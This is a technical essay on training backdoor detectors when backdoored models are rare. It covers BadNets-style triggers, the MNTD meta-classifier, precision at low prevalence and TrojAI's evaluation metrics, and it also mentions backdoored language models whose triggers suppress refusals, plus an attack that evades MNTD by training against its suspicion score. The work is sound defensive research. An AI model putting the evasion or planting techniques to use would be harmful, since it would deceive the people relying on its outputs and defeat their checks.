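# Training backdoor detectors when clean models greatly outnumber backdoored ones

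## Backdoored models and detectors that learn from collections of models

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model, either during training or by altering the finished model. Many papers call it a Trojan. The backdoored model works normally on ordinary inputs but misbehaves when an input contains a trigger, a pattern chosen by the attacker. Researchers have proposed many ways to find backdoored models before anyone relies on them. One family of detectors learns to tell clean models from backdoored ones by training on a collection of both, but the mix in that collection rarely resembles the mix where the detector is used.

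In the standard example of a backdoored model, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a network to tell stop signs, speed-limit signs and warning signs apart in American traffic photographs. To plant the backdoor, they copied some of the training images of stop signs, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, labelled the copies as speed-limit signs, and trained the network on the originals and copies together. The backdoored network was 89.3% accurate on unaltered photographs, compared with 90.0% for a clean network. It classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when the yellow square was added. Gu and colleagues then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

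A buyer who tested this network on held-out photographs would find nothing wrong, because none of the photographs would contain a yellow square. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) defines a backdoored model f with two equations. Ordinary testing checks only the first, f(x) = y, where x is a clean input and y is its correct label. The second is f(B(x)) = t, where B is the operation that adds the trigger and t is the attacker's target label.

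Backdoor attacks can vary widely. The trigger can be a faint pattern spread over the whole image, and it can make the model label each class as the next one instead of assigning every image to a single target class. Language models can be backdoored too. *ToxScreen* (2026) is a benchmark of roughly 800 backdoored language models, with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, whose triggers have effects such as suppressing refusals or steering the sentiment of an answer. Research on defences still relies heavily on small image classifiers. *SoK* (2025), a survey of 183 backdoor defences, found that over 73% of them had been tested on MNIST (handwritten digits) or CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes).

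### Inputs, training data and whole models

A defender can look for a backdoor in three places. Input-level detection checks each incoming input for a trigger. Dataset-level detection searches the training data for poisoned examples. Model-level detection, the subject from here on, checks whether the trained model contains a backdoor.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, argue that the model level is the most widely applicable of the three. Dataset-level detection cannot catch an attacker who edited the model's parameters directly, and it needs training data that the recipient of a model seldom has. Input-level detection adds work every time someone uses the model, whereas a model-level check happens once. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, also chose the model level for TrojAI, its programme on backdoor detection.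 Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, that many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and have little or no view of the training. However, a single check can miss later tampering, and Yu and colleagues point to attacks that flip bits in a model that is already running.

Some model-level detectors examine a single suspect model without learning from a collection. Trigger inversion, for example, searches class by class for a pattern that would push inputs into that class, and flags the model if one class needs a suspiciously small pattern. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, especially as the models grew. But it is slow. Yu and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse, a well-known version, needs more than eight days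 for a model with 250 classes. The learned detector of Xu and colleagues takes about 14 hours to prepare for a digit-recognition task, nearly all of it spent training example models, and then inspects each model in under three milliseconds. That preparation is worthwhile for someone who screens thousands of models for the same task, but hard to justify for checking just one.

### Writing a model as a list of numbers

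An image classifier learns from a set of images, each written as a list of numbers and paired with a label. Standard learning algorithms can learn from a collection of neural networks in the same way, if each network is converted into a list of numbers of fixed length and labeled "clean" or "backdoored". Xu and colleagues call this approach meta neural analysis and the resulting classifier a meta-classifier. The approach belongs to a wider field called weight-space learning, which *The Reference Matters* (2026) describes as aiming to predict some attribute of a model directly from its parameters.

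For a detector that learns from a collection of models, each training example is a whole network. A detector trained on 4,000 networks has 4,000 examples, however many images each network was trained on, and each example requires a full training run.

Networks are hard to compare by their raw weights because two networks that behave identically can have quite different lists of weights. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* that swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, and making the matching swap in the next layer, doesn't change the network's behaviour. Even a hidden layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 possible orderings.

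Query responses avoid the problem because they depend only on a model's inputs and outputs. Xu and colleagues feed every model the same k inputs and join the outputs end to end. A model with c classes returns c confidence scores for each input, so the list has k × c entries. With the ten queries they use, a classifier for the digits 0 to 9 is represented by 100 numbers. Because every model gets the same queries in the same order, the 37th number is always the score for the digit 6 on the fourth query, and each entry can be compared across models.

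The ten queries don't need to contain the attacker's trigger, which the defender doesn't know. The method relies on backdoored models differing from clean ones on some inputs that the defender can find. Because the two kinds of model behave alike on most random inputs, Xu and colleagues tune the queries. They start from random noise and adjust the queries by gradient descent while training the meta-classifier, so that the responses separate the two kinds as well as possible. This tuning requires access to the internals of the defender's own example models. The defender needs only the suspect model's responses to the ten queries, so the method works even when the model's owner offers only a prediction service.

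Some evidence from outside security suggests that responses are a good representation of a model. *Deep Linear Probe Generators for Weight Space Learning* (2024) compared simple probing, which records a network's responses to chosen inputs, with a method that treats the network as a graph of connected neurons. Probing did better, and the graph method matched it only when it also received probe responses.

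Defenders with access to a model's internals can also examine its weights or its internal representations, meaning the activity of its hidden neurons as it processes an input. Yu and colleagues look for a class with anomalous parameters, using only the weights and biases of the final layer. In *OCGEC*, Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2023) keep the weights of all the convolutional layers and turn the network into a graph with a node for each filter. Gu and colleagues found groups of hidden neurons in their traffic-sign networks that fired only when the sticker was present, although a defender without the sticker could not have triggered them so easily. Reese and colleagues report that analysing weights worked best on smaller models for which reference models were available, and that its effectiveness fell sharply on large, complex models.

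### Shadow models and target models

To get rows with trustworthy labels for the table, the defender trains shadow models. These are small models for the same task as the target model, which is the model under inspection and was trained by someone else. In the experiments of Xu and colleagues, the defender had 2% of the original training data and the attacker had 50%, so the shadow models were much worse than the target models. On CIFAR-10, clean shadow models reached 39% accuracy and clean target models 61%. This lower accuracy need not matter as long as the difference between clean and backdoored shadow models resembles the difference between clean and backdoored target models. Every detector that learns from both clean and backdoored shadow models depends on this resemblance.

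A defender then has two options, one of which is to train both clean and backdoored shadow models and fit a binary classifier to tell them apart. Because the defender doesn't know the real attacker's trigger, Xu and colleagues plant backdoors with randomly drawn settings, a technique they call jumbo learning. They train 2,048 backdoored shadow models and 2,048 clean ones.

The other way is to train only clean shadow models. The detector learns the range clean models fall in and flags anything outside it. A common tool is the one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which learns a boundary around examples of a single class. Jiang and colleagues favour training on clean models because a defender can rarely get enough poisoned data. The approach also doesn't require guessing what the attacker did. Its drawback is that it detects difference from the clean examples rather than backdoors themselves,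 so it may flag a harmless target model that was trained in an unusual way and miss a carefully made backdoored one.

Some detectors combine the two approaches. Berta, Danner and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario*, score a model by its median distance from a few clean reference models, and use backdoored models only to set the distance above which a model is flagged. They need fewer than 30 models in total, whereas two earlier meta-classifiers that they discuss needed more than 1,000. But their method relies on the strong assumption that the defender knows the full training data and training recipe of the model under test.

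### Measuring a detector on ten models

However the defender trains it, a model-level detector usually gives each model a score, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. Suppose a defender tests a detector on five backdoored models, which score 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.60 and 0.30, and five clean ones, which score 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.05. The defender then picks a threshold and flags every model that scores above it.

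The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of backdoored models that the detector flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that it flags, so each rate covers only one kind of model.

| Threshold | Backdoored models flagged | Clean models flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 60% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

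Lowering the threshold catches more backdoors but also raises more false alarms. Yu and colleagues report a TPR of 97.17% and an FPR of 0.95% for their final-layer method.

The AUC, or "area under the curve", summarises the scores without fixing a threshold. The curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly picked backdoored model scores higher than a randomly picked clean one. The ten models form 25 such pairs. The top three backdoored models score higher than all five clean ones, which accounts for 15 pairs. The backdoored model at 0.60 scores higher than four clean models, and the one at 0.30 scores higher than three. The total is 22 pairs out of 25, or an AUC of 88%. Guessing would give 50%, and ranking every backdoored model above every clean one would give 100%.

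Xu and colleagues report their results as AUC, which TrojAI later adopted. The programme at first used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident wrong answers. According to Reese and colleagues, the teams spent much of their time adjusting their stated probabilities to improve their cross-entropy scores, when their detectors were already separating the models reasonably well. Switching to AUC removed that distraction. However, AUC does not set a threshold, so anyone who uses a detector still has to choose one.

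Some false positives result from how "clean" is defined. A clean model has no deliberately planted backdoor, but it can still have serious flaws. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", weaknesses that models acquire on their own by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can sometimes exploit these just like a planted trigger. TrojAI's teams struggled with false positives throughout, often because a detector had picked up ordinary misclassification in a badly trained model. Such detections count as errors in the FPR, though the model's owner might well want to know about the flaws.

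### Two meanings of "class imbalance"

Papers on backdoors use "class imbalance" to mean two unrelated things. In the first sense, the classes are the categories a single model learns to recognise. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, study this kind of imbalance, measured as the size of the largest class in the training data divided by the size of the smallest. They find that when this ratio is high, the same number of poisoned images makes a more effective backdoor, and existing methods are worse at finding the poisoned images. In one test on MNIST, an established method caught 61.8% of the poisoned images at a ratio of 2 and 0.1% at a ratio of 200.

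In the second sense, the classes are "clean" and "backdoored", and each example is a whole model. Only this second imbalance is at issue here, and it is independent of the first. For example, a repository could hold 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, even if every model was trained on equal numbers of each road sign. The "one class" in "one-class detector" also has this second sense, since it refers to the clean models used to train the detector, regardless of how many categories those models can recognise.

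Benchmarks mostly avoid the second imbalance by including roughly equal numbers of backdoored and clean models. TrojAI produced 19,264 models in total and planted backdoors in roughly half. For each standard attack, Xu and colleagues tested their detector on 256 backdoored target models and 256 clean ones. But they note that most models people receive are benign, so the prevalence of backdoors, meaning their share among the models a defender screens, would be far below one half. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detection methods on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They write that hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild.

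## How the share of backdoored models changes what an alarm means

Anyone acting on a detector's alarm wants to know how likely the flagged model is to be backdoored. This is the precision, the share of flagged models that are backdoored, and it depends on the prevalence as well as on the detector. The TPR and FPR alone are not enough to calculate it, because the TPR is measured only on backdoored models and the FPR only on clean ones.

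Let p be the prevalence. Of all the models screened, a share p × TPR are backdoored and flagged, and a share (1 − p) × FPR are clean and flagged. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms gives

precision = (p × TPR) / (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR)

Suppose a defender screens 10,000 models with a detector that has a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5%.

| Prevalence | Backdoored models | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
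|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 1% | 100 | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 10 | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

The detector is the same in every row. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, 19 of every 20 alarms are true. In a repository where one model in a thousand is backdoored, about one alarm in 54 is true.

The same calculation is easier to do mentally with odds. An alarm multiplies the odds that a model is backdoored by TPR/FPR, which is 19 for this detector. Odds of 1 to 999 before the alarm become 19 to 999 after it, or roughly 1 to 53. If there is no alarm, the odds change by a factor of (1 − TPR)/(1 − FPR), here 1/19, and fall to about 1 to 19,000. This is reassuring, although the model was almost certainly clean before the test.

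A weak alarm can still be useful. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the detector flags about 510 of 10,000 models, including nearly all the backdoored ones, and the defender can then inspect those with a slower method such as trigger inversion. If the slower method had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 9 true alarms and 25 false ones would remain. Assuming independence is optimistic, because a badly trained clean model could easily set off both detectors.

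To find the FPR at which half of all alarms are true, set the true alarms equal to the false ones, p × TPR = (1 − p) × FPR, and solve:

FPR = TPR × p / (1 − p)

With a TPR of 95%, the FPR has to be about 1% for half of the alarms to be true at a prevalence of 1%, and about 0.1% at a prevalence of 0.1%. For nine in ten alarms to be true at the lower prevalence, the FPR has to fall by another factor of nine, to about 0.01%. When backdoored models are rare, precision depends much more on the FPR than on the TPR. At a prevalence of 0.1% and an FPR of 5%, raising the TPR from 95% to 100% only raises the precision from 1.9% to 2.0%.

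### What is known about real prevalence

Nobody has measured what share of the models on public sites have a backdoor in their weights. The large published counts cover malicious code in the files that store models, which is a different problem.

Some file formats, notably those based on Python's pickle module, can run code on a user's computer when the model is loaded. An attacker can use this to open a remote shell or steal passwords, even if the neural network in the file is normal. A backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers, and it corrupts the model's answers rather than the computer. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, rate the Safetensors format as secure because it can hold only numerical data, but a Safetensors file can still contain a backdoored network. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counts a model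 as malicious if it performs a dangerous operation such as opening a network socket. A traffic-sign classifier backdoored to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit performs no such operation, so it would not be counted.

Counts of malicious code give at least some idea of how rare deliberate sabotage can be on model-sharing sites. Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest of these sites, and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, ran each model and recorded its requests to the operating system. They found 41 malicious models among 105,000 uploaded to Hugging Face in six weeks of spring 2026, or about one in 2,600, and they class two of these as real-world malware. They found none among 40,000 models on two other sites. They kept scanning Hugging Face until August and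 found another 105 among 224,164 models. These counts exclude any malicious models that the scanners missed.

The same work contains a real example of the base-rate problem. Ali and Case ran several existing scanners, which search files for suspicious functions without running the files, on 10,000 Hugging Face models. Together the scanners flagged 565 models, and manual inspection confirmed 8 as malicious, a precision of 1.4%, which is close to the bottom row of the table above. One of these scanners, PickleScan, had a precision of 83% on a test set of 84 malicious and 252 benign files, with a TPR of 94% and an FPR of 6.3%. With the same TPR and FPR but a prevalence of 8 in 10,000, its precision would be about 1.2%.

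A detector that flags everything has a precision equal to the prevalence, so even a useless detector can look effective on a test set with many malicious models. On the same 336 files, Ali and Case tested DynaHug, a one-class SVM trained on the system activity of benign text-generation models. It flagged every file and scored a precision of 25%, the share of malicious files in the set. A scanner for backdoored weights had a similar problem when Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested it on 5 backdoored and 17 clean models. It labelled four of the backdoored models "backdoored", and the fifth "suspicious" along with all 17 clean ones. A team that investigated every model with either label would investigate all 22, just as it would without the scan. Acting only on the "backdoored" label would have produced no false alarms, but zero false alarms among 17 clean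 models is compatible with a true FPR as high as 16%.

Searches for weight backdoors in public models have been far smaller. *CLIBE* (2024) presents a detector for backdoors in text classifiers that are triggered by a property of the whole text, such as its style or syntax, rather than by a fixed word. It flagged 3 of 49 models from Hugging Face. Tests with triggers produced little misclassification in two of them, and the third remains under suspicion. But the detector's FPR reached 7.5% on some tasks in controlled tests, and at that rate 49 clean models would produce between three and four alarms. The scan is therefore consistent with either one backdoored model in 49 or none. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) cites an audit in which two language models examined 103 unedited public models. One flagged a single model and gave no verdict on the other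 102, and the other flagged two. TrojAI's search of public repositories found no coordinated attack, but it doesn't provide a percentage of backdoored models either.

The only figure offered in a paper on model-level detection comes from the first version of *OCGEC*, which states without a source that only "a few percent of models" contain backdoors. That would be many times the measured rate of malicious code, though the two rates need not be similar. Weight backdoors could be rarer, since the attacker has to train a convincing model and then wait for someone to use it on an input with the trigger. They could also be more common, since the sites' routine scans look for malicious code and would miss them. Until someone measures the rate of backdoored models, a defender who screens a public repository would do better to calculate precision across a range of rates, perhaps from 0.01% to 1%,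 than to rely on a single guess.

### When to assume a higher prevalence

The p in the formula refers to the pool a model came from. For a single model, it is the defender's probability, before running the detector, that the model has a backdoor. That probability can reasonably be much higher than the average for a public repository, for example if the supplier has already delivered one backdoored model or an investigation has found that an intruder had access to the training servers. Reese and colleagues considered an attacker who downloads a well-known model, adds a backdoor and re-uploads it under a similar name. A near-copy from an unknown account therefore deserves more suspicion than the original.

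Bulut studied updates from a single supplier. A team has a base model that it trusts and receives an update, a version that the supplier has trained further. A script summarises on one page how the weights have changed, and a language model reads the page together with a short description of what the update should do. In the main test, where the backdoor made a code-writing model send web requests to the wrong host, this detector flagged 40 of 47 backdoored updates (a TPR of 85%) and 7 of 320 clean ones (an FPR of 2.2%).

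If one update in a thousand were backdoored, an alarm from this reader would be right about 4% of the time. That rises to 28% at one in a hundred and 81% at one in ten. The same alarm might therefore justify only a second look at an update from a trusted partner, but would be a good reason to reject one from a supplier already under suspicion. The 81% is uncertain because Bulut gives an upper limit of 4.07% for the FPR, at 95% confidence, which would reduce the precision at one in ten to 70%.

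A high prevalence does not make up for a detector that misses the attack. The same reader flagged none of 48 backdoored updates when the supplier had used LoRA, a kind of training that uses fewer resources by changing a model through small added matrices. The defender also has to choose p before seeing the result, because raising p in response to an alarm and then putting the higher value into the formula counts the same evidence twice.

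### Three places where the ratio enters

The ratio of clean to backdoored models can differ among a detector's training set, the models used to choose its threshold, and its test set. A detector trained on balanced data was therefore not necessarily tested on balanced data.

The ratio of clean to backdoored models in the training set affects what a detector's scores mean. A classifier that outputs probabilities learns how common each class is as well as what it looks like. If half of its training examples are backdoored, an output of 50% means the evidence favors neither class. In a repository where 1% of models are backdoored, a model with that score has only about a 1% chance of being backdoored. Users can correct the scores for this difference without retraining the detector. A one-class detector trains only on clean models, so its training set has no such ratio.

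The ratio of backdoored to clean models can do more harm in the set used to choose a threshold, because the threshold fixes the FPR. People often choose the threshold that maximises F1, the harmonic mean of precision and TPR. F1 depends on prevalence because precision does, and prevalence is 50% among the ten models scored earlier, five backdoored and five clean.

| Threshold | TPR | FPR | F1 at 50% prevalence | F1 at 1% prevalence |
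|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 60% | 0% | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.50 | 80% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 100% | 40% | 0.83 | 0.05 |

With equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, the lowest threshold is best, though it flags 40% of clean models. At a prevalence of 1%, it is the worst of the three, and the highest is best by a wide margin. (Five clean models are far too few to establish an FPR of 0%, but the reversal doesn't depend on the exact value.) *CLIBE* chose thresholds for the rival methods in its comparison by best F1, subject to an FPR of at most 10%, and most of its tests used equal numbers, with 40 backdoored and 40 benign models.

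A defender can avoid this by setting the threshold from clean models alone. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) sets it from a single clean model, whose scores serve as the baseline for judging others. But backdoored models can still influence the tuning of a detector trained on clean ones. Jiang and colleagues fit their one-class detector to clean models, but they decided when to stop training partly by its AUC on the test set, which contained equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

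The share of backdoored models in the test set affects accuracy, precision and F1. For example, when 1% of the models are backdoored, a detector that calls every model clean is 99% accurate. The share doesn't affect TPR, FPR or AUC on average, because TPR uses only backdoored models, FPR uses only clean ones, and AUC compares one model of each kind.

### Why researchers choose equal numbers

Researchers have no existing collection of backdoored models caught in real use, so they make their own and can choose any ratio of clean to backdoored models. Each new example of either kind requires a training run, and equal numbers of the two give the most information for a fixed number of runs.

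Suppose the detector relies on one feature, say a model's score on one query, and that this feature varies with standard deviation σ among models of either kind. The detector needs to know how far apart the two averages are. With n_b backdoored models and n_c clean ones, the variance of the estimated difference is

σ² × (1/n_b + 1/n_c)

For a fixed total number of models, the variance of the estimated difference is smallest when n_b = n_c. Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models, half of them backdoored. If only 1% had been backdoored (41 backdoored and 4,055 clean), the variance would have been 25 times larger, and they would have needed about 103,000 models at that share to estimate the difference equally well. Real detectors combine many features, and the two kinds of model may not vary equally, but having only a few examples of one kind has much the same effect.

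Testing at the natural ratio would be even less practical. Xu and colleagues used 256 backdoored models in each of their standard tests, and at a prevalence of 0.1%, a test set with that many would need 256,000 models. Measuring the TPR on one group and the FPR on another, then combining them with the formula for whatever prevalence seems plausible, requires far fewer models. A balanced test set is adequate for this, provided that nobody treats its precision or accuracy as a forecast for a repository.

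Testing on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models is a poorer choice when the FPR has to be very low. With 128 clean models, a single false alarm is an FPR of 0.8%, so the test cannot distinguish a detector with an FPR of 0.1% from one with 0.5%, although the second would produce five times as many false alarms in use. Adding clean models then helps more than adding backdoored ones. Bulut decided in advance that the upper limit on the FPR had to be below 5%, which is presumably why the test used 320 clean updates and only 47 with the main backdoor.

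### Were *OCGEC*'s rivals trained on equal numbers?

Advocates of one-class detectors often start by claiming that other detectors need balanced training data. Jiang and colleagues compare *OCGEC* with six methods and write that all but one "are trained for binary classification using equal numbers of benign and backdoor models". The exception is MNTD-OCC, the one-class version of Xu and colleagues' detector.

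This does not accurately describe the published methods. Mirzaei and colleagues separate trigger inversion from meta-classifiers, and only meta-classifiers train on a collection of models. Neural Cleanse uses trigger inversion. STRIP, another of the six, was designed to check individual inputs by perturbing each one strongly and looking at how the predictions respond. As first published, neither method trains a classifier on models, so the balance between clean and backdoored models can affect them only when someone sets a threshold or runs a test.

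The statement may refer to adapted versions. Jiang and colleagues adapted STRIP, Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures to assess whole models. But according to the first version of their paper, the adapted Spectral Signatures averages its scores over the training data, which doesn't require a balanced collection of models. Neural Cleanse already assessed whole models and is not among the methods they list as adapted.

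The criticism applies to Xu and colleagues' main detector, but the comparison includes only that detector's one-class version. *OCGEC*'s advantage over the six rivals therefore can't show whether training on clean models alone works better than training on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models.

The first version of the paper also reverses the imbalance. In its introduction, Jiang and colleagues write that in real-world detection benign samples are "considerably outnumbered by the number of backdoor samples", although a few paragraphs earlier they say that only a few percent of models have backdoors. The reversal is almost certainly a slip, and the later version omits the sentence, so that version is the safer one to cite for the direction of the imbalance. The first version's abstract doesn't reverse the imbalance, but it overstates the case in saying that existing methods require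 "equal and huge numbers" of clean and backdoor samples.

### TrojAI's rounds and its change of metric

TrojAI, a large and careful programme, measured detectors in a way that does not account for the share of models that are backdoored. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, built most of the models and ran the tests. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists 27 datasets from June 2020 to December 2024, after a trial round. They range from image classifiers to language models and malware detectors.

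In the detection rounds that Reese and colleagues describe, NIST gave teams a public training set of models for building their detectors and kept a test set and a holdout set private. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained program, which NIST ran on the test set without a network connection. Teams could resubmit roughly every 12 hours, so they could use their scores to tune a detector to the test models. NIST kept the holdout set to reveal such tuning. It also reduced the training sets over time to encourage detectors that need few examples. The first image round had 1,000 training models, and a language-model round in April 2024 had 12.

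Half the models were poisoned in the June 2020 round, according to NIST, and in the August 2020 holdout set, according to NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*. In February 2023, half of 128 object-detection models were poisoned, according to NIST's *trojan detection software challenge object detection feb2023 train*. The programme's final report gives an overall share of roughly 50%, which suggests that other rounds were similar.

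The clean models were also better trained than those in a typical repository. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST made its models as accurate as it could and set a minimum accuracy for release, to limit false positives from badly trained models. It held back more than 28,000 others, some because they missed the minimum and some because they were surplus. The accuracy filter made the rounds a fairer test of whether a detector had found a backdoor. But a public repository has no such filter, so a detector's FPR there could well be higher than in the rounds. Precision calculated from the rounds' FPR would then be too high, even with the right prevalence.

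Cross-entropy, the programme's original metric, scores the probability that a detector assigns to a backdoor. For a clean model with a stated probability q, the penalty is −ln(1 − q). The penalty is 2.3 when q is 0.9, 6.9 when q is 0.999, and infinite when q is 1. With a flagging threshold of 0.5, each of these is the same false alarm. Teams learned to clip their probabilities to keep them from getting too close to 0 or 1.

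NIST moved to AUC because of this problem with the stated probabilities. Reese and colleagues don't mention prevalence as a reason, but the change mattered for prevalence too. Cross-entropy rewards probabilities that match the mix of models in the test, so teams had been adjusting theirs to a test set in which half the models were backdoored. Those probabilities would be far too high in almost any repository. AUC uses only the order of the scores, so it does not reward this adjustment.

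However, AUC gives equal weight to all parts of the ranking, and a defender facing a low prevalence cares only about the very top. A detector that scores 90% of backdoored models above every clean model and the other 10% below every clean model has an AUC of 90%. So does a detector that scores 10% of clean models above every backdoored model and the other 90% below every backdoored model. If each screens 10,000 models, ten of them backdoored, the first can find nine of the ten with no false alarms, given a suitable threshold. The second can't find any until it has flagged 999 clean models.

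## Training on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, then correcting for rarity

A binary detector trained on equal numbers of clean and backdoored models gives scores that are too high for a repository where almost no models are backdoored. The defender can keep the balanced training set and then use one line of arithmetic to adjust the scores for the prevalence expected in use. The reliability of the adjusted scores depends on how the detector produced the original ones.

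Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD), which Xu and colleagues posted in 2019 and published in 2021, trains a detector on the query responses of 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models. The clean models are simple to make because the defender only has to train the same network repeatedly on one small clean dataset, with different random starting weights each time. The backdoored models also need triggers, which the defender has to invent.

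### Inventing triggers with jumbo learning

Jumbo learning draws every trigger from a single formula. A clean input x becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · ((1 − α) · t + α · x)

and its label becomes y_t, the target label. The mask m is 1 wherever the trigger covers the input and 0 elsewhere, so it sets the trigger's shape and position. The pattern t holds the trigger's own pixel values. The transparency α sets how much of the original shows through. Suppose a covered pixel has a brightness of 0.2 and the pattern has 0.9 at that point. With α = 0 the pixel becomes 0.9, as if under an opaque sticker. With α = 0.8 it becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.34, which is only a faint tint.

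For each backdoored shadow model, the defender draws a new setting at random. For images, there is a 20% chance that the trigger covers the whole picture, with α between 0.8 and 0.95. Otherwise it is a randomly placed square two to five pixels wide, and α is either 0 (a quarter of the time) or between 0.5 and 0.8. The pixel values and the target label are also random. The defender then picks a poisoning rate between 5% and 50% and copies that share of the training inputs. After applying the trigger to the copies and relabeling them, the defender trains a network on the originals and the copies. The formula also covers sound, where m marks a stretch of time. For text, the trigger is a random phrase of one or two words.

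Xu and colleagues ensured that no shadow model used exactly the same attack setting as a target model in the test. But the attacker's triggers in their main experiments were also random small squares and faint full-image patterns, drawn from nearly the same ranges. The main results therefore apply to attacks that closely resemble the training examples.

### Tuning the queries and the classifier together

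MNTD's classifier is a small neural network with two fully connected layers. It takes the joined responses to the ten queries and returns one number, higher for a more suspicious model. Write R_i(X) for the responses of shadow model i to the query set X, b_i for its label (1 if backdoored, 0 if clean) and θ for the classifier's parameters. Training looks for the X and θ that minimise

Σ L(META(R_i(X); θ), b_i)

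where META is the classifier, L is the cross-entropy penalty and the sum runs over all the shadow models.

MNTD can adjust X as well as θ because every step from query to penalty is differentiable. The defender computes how the penalty would change if a given query pixel were slightly brighter, working backwards through the classifier and then through the shadow model, whose weights stay fixed. Each round of training adjusts the pixels and the classifier's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty.

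Without this tuning, the AUC fell by up to 30% in Xu and colleagues' tests. The tuned queries for handwritten digits emphasise small local patterns. Xu and colleagues suggest this is because most of the jumbo triggers are small and local. If so, the assumptions built into jumbo learning affect the queries as well as the classifier.

### MNTD's accuracy and cost

Xu and colleagues ran nine tests on five tasks: handwritten digits, small colour pictures, spoken commands, household electricity records and film reviews. Although the defender had only 2% of the training data and the attacker had 50%, the average AUC was 97.1%. It ranged from 89.2% on film reviews to 99.99% on digits with a blended trigger.

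Almost all of the 14 hours of preparation for digit recognition is spent training 4,096 shadow models, which take about 12 seconds each on one graphics card. Xu and colleagues found that 128 models of each kind already gave good results, and training those would take under an hour. Larger networks take longer, however. If one shadow model took a day to train, training 4,096 on a single machine would take 11 years.

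The detector also caught many attacks that jumbo learning does not produce. Its AUC was between 89% and 99.9% on triggers with shapes such as an apple, a heart or a watermark. It reached at least 98.6% on backdoors that shift every class to the next one, and at least 98.9% on an attack that retrains a finished model without access to its training data. It did less well on network architectures missing from its training set. On models that tell cats from dogs, its AUC for these architectures was 81% to 90%, though these tests used far fewer shadow models.

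An attacker who knows the queries and the classifier can defeat MNTD by adding its suspicion score to the backdoored model's training loss. Xu and colleagues report that such models always evaded the basic detector. As a countermeasure, they give the classifier random parameters that the attacker can't know and train only the queries. This version's AUC ranged from 76% to 97% against an attacker who had prepared for a different random classifier.

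*Universal Litmus Patterns Revealing Backdoor Attacks in CNNs* (Kolouri, 2020) describes a similar detector for convolutional networks, the usual kind for images. The detector feeds a fixed set of patterns to a network and uses the network's outputs to classify it as clean or corrupted. Kolouri tested the detector on thousands of networks.

### Balanced detectors that read weights

A defender who has the model file can instead train a classifier on the weights of equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained a logistic regression to separate the two. It multiplies each weight of the inspected model by a learned coefficient, adds the products and an intercept, and converts the total into a probability that the model is backdoored. The models used to train it must have the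 same architecture as the model it inspects.

A network can have hundreds of millions of weights, while the training set has at most a few hundred networks, so a rule that used every weight would fit noise. Huster and colleagues first pick the 25 weight tensors (blocks of weights, such as one layer's) that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. They then measure how well each weight in those tensors separates the two, and keep the best 1,000.

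The remaining preparation depends on how the models were initialized. If they are all fine-tuned copies of one public model, the detector subtracts that model's weights, leaving only what fine-tuning changed. If they started from random weights, their neurons are in arbitrary order, so the thousandth weight in one network doesn't correspond to the thousandth in another. In that case, Huster and colleagues sort the weights in each tensor from smallest to largest, which loses each weight's position but makes the lists comparable. They tested this on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition that provided 125 clean and 125 backdoored training models for each task. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on German road signs. The method generally needed about 50 training models, far fewer than MNTD.

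Reese and colleagues describe another weight-based detector from TrojAI. It computes summary statistics for each layer, such as the mean, spread and various measures of size, and gives them to a standard classifier such as a random forest. Its AUC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 over seven rounds. Both detectors have results for four of those rounds.

| TrojAI round | Linear classifier: AUC | Linear classifier: cross-entropy | Weight statistics: AUC | Weight statistics: cross-entropy |
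|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13, object detection | 0.52 | 1.14 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
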